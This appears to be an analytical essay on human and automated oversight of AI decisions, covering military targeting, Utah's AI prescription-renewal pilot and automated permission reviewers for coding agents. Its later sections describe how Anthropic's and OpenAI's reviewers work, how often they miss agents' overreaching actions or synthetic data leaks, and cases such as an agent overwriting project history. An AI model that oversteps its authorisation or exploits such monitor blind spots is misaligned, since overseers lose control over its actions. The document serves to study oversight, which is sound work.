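Reviewers of military targets may have very little time, and outsiders can seldom find out what they saw. In *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024), Abraham reported on an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. Such a check would miss almost every case where the system had marked the wrong man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

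Much less is known about the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026.

The school strike killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a military targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

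Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

The public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether the outdated intelligence reached commanders through it, or what the person who approved the strike could see. The pace of the campaign, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, does not answer these questions either, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have chosen some of them long before. If a reviewer had only the same outdated record as the system, she might not have found the mistake even with an hour of careful reading, and would have needed a newer source, such as a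 recent photograph of the site.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, while others require human discretion or "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably.

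He then argues that when governments adopt such rules anyway, an agency can answer criticism of a flawed system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public feels safer than it should, and the agency and its supplier can blame the person when something goes wrong. The rule therefore legitimises a system that the agency perhaps should not use at all.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. The public or its representatives would then be able to review the agency's justification and reject it.

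The first step of his argument is too strong as a general claim, since staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI support. But results vary so much between tasks that an agency cannot assume its own reviewers will succeed, which is enough reason to test them first.

Organisations use human involvement as a defence, which gives some support to the second step. SCHUFA said that lenders made the decisions, Uber pointed to its human reviews, and most of the employers in the ICO's study thought their managers' involvement meant the software was only an aid. None of these examples shows that oversight rules led an organisation to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

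The British rules also give organisations an incentive to add human reviewers, which fits Green's concern. The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved. An employer can therefore add a reviewer and stop offering rejected candidates the specific right to contest the result, even if the reviewer catches few mistakes.

The best reply to Green is that review does more than catch errors. It can give people someone to appeal to, make a named person answer for the decision, and bring in facts the system lacks. For example, a caseworker may know that a tenant missed her rent because she was in hospital. A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the system on average to provide any of these benefits.

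Appeals help some patients who are denied treatment, but most denials are never appealed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers denied in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials, so many people obtained treatment because someone reviewed their case again. This doesn't mean that four-fifths of all denials were wrong, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case. The figures also include denials made without AI.

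Appeals usually come after the commit point, so their value supports letting people challenge decisions rather than having someone approve each one beforehand. The other two benefits depend on real review. A caseworker with ten seconds to review a case cannot use her local knowledge, and it is unfair to hold her responsible for facts she had no time to read. The reply gives good reasons to keep people involved, but it does not justify the nominal review that Green criticises.

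### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator bears the moral and legal consequences of the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

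A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how hard such cases are to judge. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking was also off, because Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone.

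US accident investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

She could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task, which Mackworth's experiments showed people do badly, and had removed a safeguard that might have compensated for a lapse. Both she and the company could have prevented the death, yet only she faced criminal punishment.

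Nominal review makes this kind of outcome more likely. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. An organisation that sets a caseload of 3,000 files a day makes it impossible for an official to read them properly, even if her name appears on every decision. Assigning blame fairly therefore requires records of the reviewer's workload, the information on her screen and what happened when she or her colleagues objected. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing organisations, recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, and giving reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time.

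## When an action should wait for a human

Where the law doesn't require a person to decide first, an organisation has to choose which actions to hold for approval and which to check afterwards. The choice depends largely on how much of the damage someone could still repair after discovering a mistake.

### Degrees of reversibility

Most actions are only partly reversible, so it is more useful to ask what someone can undo, who can undo it, how much money or effort that takes, and how long it stays possible. The answers differ widely for five actions an AI system might propose.

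| Action | What someone can undo | Who can do it, and at what cost | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code under version control, which keeps earlier versions | The whole edit | Any developer with access, in seconds | As long as the project keeps its history |
| Sending an email | Nothing after it arrives, though a correction may limit the harm | The sender, at the cost of some embarrassment | A few seconds, if the email service delays sending |
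| Making a bank transfer | The payment, if the money is still in the recipient's account | The two banks, with staff time and sometimes a legal dispute | Until the recipient spends or moves the money |
| Issuing a prescription | The doses that the patient has not yet taken | The prescriber or pharmacist, with a phone call, or the patient | Until the patient takes the medicine |
| Releasing a weapon | The strike, if the operator can divert or disable the weapon in flight | The operator, who loses the weapon | Seconds or minutes, until impact |

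Undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. A developer can restore yesterday's code in seconds, but if an AI agent's faulty version ran overnight and deleted customer records, restoring the code won't bring them back. The consequences become hard to reverse once the code runs on live data, so a person's approval is more valuable right before it runs than when the agent edits the file.

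Refusing or delaying an action can also cause lasting harm. A patient whose prescription renewal waits three days for a doctor may miss three days of tablets. A welfare office can repay a pension it wrongly stopped, but the pensioner may have lost her flat in the meantime.

An organisation can often make an action easier to undo instead of hiring someone to approve it. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move deleted files to a folder that it empties once a month, or release large payments at the end of the day. Such a delay helps only if a person or program checks for mistakes before it ends.

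### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer. If this figure held everywhere, an organisation could have people approve every irreversible action, and they would review only eight of every thousand actions.

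The figure is an average over very different kinds of work. Software engineering made up about half of the agents' activity, and most edits to code are easy to undo. The bank's agent from the first section takes eight actions for each of its fifty complaints, and three of the eight are hard to undo: writing to the shop, paying the refund and replying to the customer. That makes 150 of its 400 actions, or about 38%.

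An AI model also made the classification, and it had limited information about each action. A command that runs a script can look harmless even when the script deletes a database. An organisation that wants people to approve only irreversible actions therefore needs a reliable way to recognise them in advance, because any it misses will go ahead without review.

### When a person is too slow

Sometimes the damage happens before anyone could read a request for approval. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to react. A human overseer can't learn enough about the situation in that time to take over safely. Gaube and colleagues describe taking over from a failing AI system as one of an overseer's jobs, but they note that doing it safely requires this knowledge.

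When events move too fast for a person to intervene, only an automatic stop can help. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. As selling of a major share-index futures contract accelerated, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to the US regulators' report on the crash, prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

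People still have to set the limit that triggers an automatic stop, test it, and decide when the system may start again. They also have to make sure stopping is safe. A pause in trading gives buyers time to return, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because it has mistaken a plastic bag for a child may cause a crash.

### A rule for choosing between prior review and a later audit

When a person does have time to decide, a short calculation can show whether an action should wait for her. It needs five quantities:

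- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful action takes effect and nobody repairs any of the damage.
- q is the catch rate of prior review.
- b is the share of harmful actions that a later audit finds.
- r is the share of the loss that the organisation can still recover when it finds the mistake.

With no check at all, the expected loss per action is pL. Prior review stops a share q of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to pL(1 − q). An audit finds a share b of them and recovers a share r of the loss in each, so it reduces the expected loss to pL(1 − br). Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of prior review:

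pL(1 − br) − pL(1 − q) = pL(q − br)

An organisation should therefore choose prior review if pL(q − br) is greater than the extra cost of prior review over the audit, including the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes a loss of $50,000, so pL is $50. A reviewer would stop 60% of the harmful actions, and an audit would find 90%. The table compares an action that is easy to repair with one that is not.

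| Expected loss per action | 95% of the loss is recoverable | 10% of the loss is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Prior review | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Later audit | $7.25 | $45.50 |
| Advantage of prior review | −$12.75 | $25.50 |

In the first case, the audit is better even if the two checks cost the same, because it finds more of the mistakes and the organisation can repair nearly all of the damage. In the second case, the audit still finds more mistakes, but mostly too late to repair the damage, so prior review is worth up to $25.50 more per action. The two are equally good when the recoverable share of the loss equals q divided by b, which is two-thirds with these catch rates.

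The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. Catch rates in the experiments on supervising agents ranged from 13.6% to 75.8%. If only 10% of the loss is recoverable, prior review would be worth $2.30 more per action at the lowest rate and $33.40 more at the highest. An organisation that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate can't tell which figure is closer to its own.

The value of r also falls with time. A bank may recover all of a mistaken transfer if it finds the mistake within an hour, but none of it after a month. An audit that finds 90% of mistakes but takes a month can therefore be worth less than one that finds half of them the same day.

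Many organisations will use both checks. If an audit is already in place and is as good at finding the errors a reviewer misses as it is at finding other errors, adding prior review saves pLq(1 − br) per action, which is $4.35 when 95% of the loss is recoverable and $27.30 when 10% is. The saving is smaller if the reviewer and the audit miss the same errors, because the reviewer then mostly stops errors that the audit would have found anyway.

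### What the rule leaves out

Unlike the earlier test of whether review is worth having, the rule leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions and each mistake costs $100, this adds about $5 to the cost of reviewing each action. An audit also raises false alarms, but these usually take up only an investigator's time because the action has already gone ahead.

Expected cost also treats a catastrophe like a collection of small losses. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $50 billion has the same expected cost, $50, as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000. A company can absorb many losses of $50,000, but it might not survive a loss of $50 billion. If its agents took a million actions a day that each carried the one-in-a-billion risk, it should expect the larger loss about once every three years. It is safer to deny agents the power to take such actions,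 or to require approval from two people who judge separately.

A bank that counts only its own costs may also choose a cheap audit that leaves customers missing money for weeks. The same £60 loss may matter little to one customer and leave another without food.

Finally, the rule treats each mistake as separate, but an AI system can repeat one mistake thousands of times. If a faulty update makes an agent send every refund to the wrong account, the losses grow until someone notices. A person reviewing refunds before they are sent might see the problem in the first few cases. An auditor might find the pattern more easily, but only after many payments have gone out.

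The hardest number to estimate is often p, because a new system has no track record. A pilot in Utah is meant to build one by starting with human review before decisions take effect and gradually replacing it with audits.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but Utah can suspend specific rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce presented the program as a way to improve care and reduce costs.

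The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a database of pharmacy records. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
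3. The system asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health.
4. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 medicines, ranging from vitamin D and allergy tablets to blood thinners. Patients can ask for a physician at any time, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a physician.

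Physicians' involvement then decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What licensed physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase One requires review before a decision takes effect, and the later phases use audits afterwards. Press accounts differ on the details. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, based partly on interviews with the company's founders, reports that Phase Two will check only 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

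Phase Three would be a large step under the decision rule. If physicians review 10% of renewals, they can find at most 10% of the mistakes, so b is at most 0.1. Because they review monthly, a patient with a 30-day renewal may have taken most of her tablets before a physician sees the mistake, so r is small too. These audits could reveal that the system keeps making the same mistake, but they would do little for the patients already affected.

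The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no score that the system must reach before moving on. It also bases the phases on the number of patients rather than on the medicine. With 192 medicines and 250 patients, Phase One would average only 1.3 patients per medicine if each patient renewed one.

### The physicians' objections and the state's reply

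On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the physician must consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Without this assessment, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

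The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two of its officials replied that practising medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal because the pilot was in Phase One. The state also received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot. The officials invited the board to review the results with them, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

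This is a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which applies once physicians stop reviewing renewals first. The officials wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before Phase Two, but didn't say how they would measure it.

Board members were also worried that the system might be missing information. According to minutes of a Utah Medical Licensing Board meeting, Dr Smith warned that the AI's judgement can only be as good as its information, and that patients may leave out part of their medical history, intentionally or not. A physician who reviews only what the system has collected would also have trouble noticing the omission.

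In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not her blood tests, her blood pressure or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. It also acknowledged that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The office nevertheless decided not to require access to health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Busy clinicians approve them from a queue, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The office cites an estimate that about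 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help.

The office's other main argument is weaker. It reasoned that compulsory records would add little safety because the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it proposed requiring current laboratory results for four drugs on the list, three that prevent blood clots and one, chlorthalidone, that treats high blood pressure. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. These changes are sensible, and they suggest that the original list was less cautious than the office had assumed.

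Physicians outside the state government also objected. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. The college argued that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe. It said researchers should also examine whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works less well for some groups of patients. It also noted that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

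Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out in March that the evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

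### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and they limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies in place.

The decision rule shows why such a limit matters. Suppose that five renewals in 1,000 are harmful, that each harmful one does $50,000 of harm to the patient, and that prior review is worth 57% of the expected loss. Review would then be worth $142.50 per renewal to society. If the company could lose at most $200 per harmful renewal, review would be worth only 57 cents per renewal to the company, and it would have a strong financial reason to stop paying physicians to check.

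### What the pilot has found so far

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and physicians as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

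In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

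A second physician then looked at the recommended renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following picture:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
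| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| System passed the case on, and the physician thought this was right | 193 |
| System passed the case on, and the physician thought this was overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. It counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, and the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about. The second review could therefore raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also give the second physician a random sample of the renewals the first had approved.

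The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information its AI had gathered. Their agreement doesn't show what they would have decided if they had questioned the patients themselves. The state has since begun an independent review, which could help if its physicians can see the patients' full records.

The 22 renewals that neither physician approved were not necessarily dangerous, since a physician may only have wanted a recent blood test, but in Phase Two they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Whether that matters depends on the medicines, and the percentages count a vitamin the same as a blood thinner.

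The benefits are uncertain as well. The state's memorandum cites estimates linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so making renewals easier could do a lot of good. But after three months the office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Without that evidence, nobody can say how much harm prior review causes by making patients wait for a physician.

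### Where the pilot stands, and its successors

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Seven months after the launch, according to the latest published account, the pilot was still in Phase One and physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's original 12-month term ended in October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

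In October, Utah extended the approach to other treatments by adding three health pilots that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them, by the company Nolla Health, lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician will approve each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, physicians will review prescriptions daily after the system issues them, and then a sample each week. The system can prescribe only from a set of approved skin treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it with little lasting harm, so a later check is easier to justify for a cream than for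 a heart drug. Daily and weekly reviews would also find mistakes sooner than Doctronic's monthly ones.

### What a run of error-free cases proves

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes mistakes may get through 250 cases without one. If the error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time is

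e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2%, or one error in 84 renewals. After 1,000 cases without an error, the bound is about 0.3%. To get it down to one in 10,000, physicians would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

These figures assume the physicians notice every error. If they notice only a fraction q of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(qn), so it doubles when they notice half.

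| Clean cases reviewed | Reviewers notice every error | Reviewers notice half | Reviewers notice 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 21.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The last column uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with software testers. Physicians reviewing prescriptions may do much better, but nobody has published a catch rate for the Utah reviewers. The state could estimate one by planting errors, such as a renewal for a patient whose record shows a dangerous drug interaction.

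The bound also depends on how many cases physicians review. If they checked only 10% of the 1,000 patients in Phase Two, as Fierce Healthcare describes, they would review about 100 cases. The bound from a run with no errors would be 3.0% instead of 0.3%.

If physicians notice 60% of errors, 1,000 clean cases give a bound of 0.5% on p, which can justify ending prior review for some medicines but not others. Suppose that prior review costs $10 more per renewal than a monthly audit. The audit covers 10% of renewals and finds 60% of the errors in them, so b is 0.06, and half of the loss is still recoverable. With p set to the bound, prior review is worth 0.005 × L × (0.6 − 0.03) per renewal, or about $1.40 if a typical error causes $500 of harm and $142.50 if it causes $50,000. Under these assumptions, prior review should continue for any medicine for which a typical error would cause more than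 about $3,500 of harm.

A clean record also applies only to the system and the patients that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals overcautious. The newly approved cases would be ones the old version would have sent to a physician, so the earlier approvals would be little evidence of how well the new version handles them. The company would need to start counting those cases from zero.

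## Why approval is passing to automated reviewers, and how they work

Software companies have given up prior human review faster than Utah has. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released automated reviewers for their coding agents. By late November, Anthropic's was the default for interactive sessions of Claude Code.

### The cost of waiting for a person

An agent that needs approval does nothing until someone answers. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Some developers run several agents at once or leave them working overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four sessions open. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped for approval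 at 10:05 p.m., it would have waited until he next looked at his screen.

Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated reviewer. Among business customers, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. But the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt the reviewer, so it didn't necessarily cause the difference.

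Lijo calculates how much human review limits the speed of AI-assisted work. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, the work would go only about 3.6 times faster (404/(109 + 4.5)). A model that answered instantly would raise this to 3.7. Faster models save almost no further time unless review also gets faster or covers less of the work.

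### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users had already turned off some or all of the permission prompts. According to Anthropic's 2026 count, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer. That figure includes people who clicked once for something harmless, such as running tests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, which is more worrying, though some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where the agent could do little damage.

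By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can delete files or send data. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

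OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent prompts make a system less secure because users respond by switching off the limits, writing rules that are too broad, or approving commands they don't understand.

The standard an automated reviewer has to meet therefore depends on what it replaces. Anthropic describes its reviewer as a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. Its experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people are that careful.

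### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that better AI makes it more expensive to keep human reviewers vigilant. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it. Yin, Su and Li (2026) derive a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

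In the simplest form of the model, a worker receives AI outputs that are wrong with probability p. She can submit an output unchanged, or check it and correct a share q of the errors. Her employer can't observe how hard she checks, so it pays her an amount R for each output that turns out to be correct. Without checking, she earns R with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability by pq. If the effort of checking is worth k to her, she will check only if

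Rpq ≥ k, or R ≥ k/(pq)

Suppose the bank's clerk values the effort of checking each refund at £1 and catches half of the errors, and each wrong refund costs the bank £60.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct refund needed to make her check | Average loss that her checking prevents per refund |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £20 | £3.00 |
| 1% | £200 | £0.30 |
| 0.1% | £2,000 | £0.03 |

In the first row, checking is worthwhile because it prevents £3 of losses for £1 of effort. But if the bank pays only by results, it has to spend almost £20 per refund to get the clerk to check. When the AI is nearly always right, she earns almost as much by approving everything, so only a very large reward gives her a reason to check. According to Wharton, firms may respond by delaying better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

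Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a fixed reward per correct output, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated schemes, the minimum they prove grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p if the worker values every extra pound equally.

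The result depends on the rule that pay can't be negative. If the bank could fine the clerk for each missed error, it could motivate her for about £2 per refund, which would cover her effort and expected fines. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine for a single missed error would have to be £2,000. The model also assumes that she cares only about pay and effort. A clerk who takes pride in her work, or fears losing her job, would check refunds for less pay.

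As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer seed errors in a known share s of the AI's outputs and pay the worker a bonus B for each one she corrects. Checking then earns her sqB, which doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. If the bank seeded an error in one refund in 20, a bonus of £40 would be enough to make the clerk check, at an average cost of £1 per refund. This works only if she can't tell the seeded errors from real ones.

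The bonus makes vigilance affordable but not worthwhile. In the last row of the table, the bank would spend £1 to prevent a 3p loss. A much cheaper reviewer could be worth using even in that case, which is a strong argument for automating the check.

### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Its engineering account from early 2026 and Anthropic's *permission modes*, the documentation as of late November, describe the following steps:

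1. Rules set by the user or her organisation apply first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's answer. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Claude Code allows most actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project's folder, without further review. Developers can usually undo these edits through version control.
3. Almost everything else goes to a second AI model, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.
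4. In a fast first stage, this model answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
5. If the first stage says block, the same model considers the action again in a second stage, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
6. If the second stage also says block, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

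When no user was present to answer, the early version ended the run. According to the November documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent continues working.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions other than simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Leaving these out prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps hostile text in a file or web page away from the reviewer. Anthropic also found that the reviewer performed worse on a test of overreaching actions when given this material.

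Because of this omission, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few facts that the reviewer needs. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

The reviewer decides whether an action is dangerous and, if it is, whether the user authorised it. By default it blocks actions such as deleting shared data, weakening security settings and sending confidential files outside the organisation. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete everyone's branches from a shared server. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". But these limits can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule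 for anything that must never happen.

### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
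| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage blocked, so it can release actions but never block new ones. Adding it can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones. The first stage alone would stop about nine of the dangerous actions and 850 harmless ones. The two stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids 810 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if that action does less harm than the 810 false alarms.

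A single false alarm usually leads only to a retry, but frequent ones would defeat the purpose of the system. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the system would start asking the user for approval again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach that point.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The 6.6% is harder to interpret because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

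The 52 cases are also unlikely to be typical, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and an automated reviewer may miss a larger share of those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the reviewer treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

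These results are for a reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with Sonnet 5. Anthropic also improved the reviewer after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

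### How OpenAI's version differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, judges only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody reviewed the action | 9,280 |
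| Auto-review approved the action | 713 |
| Auto-review denied the action, and Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
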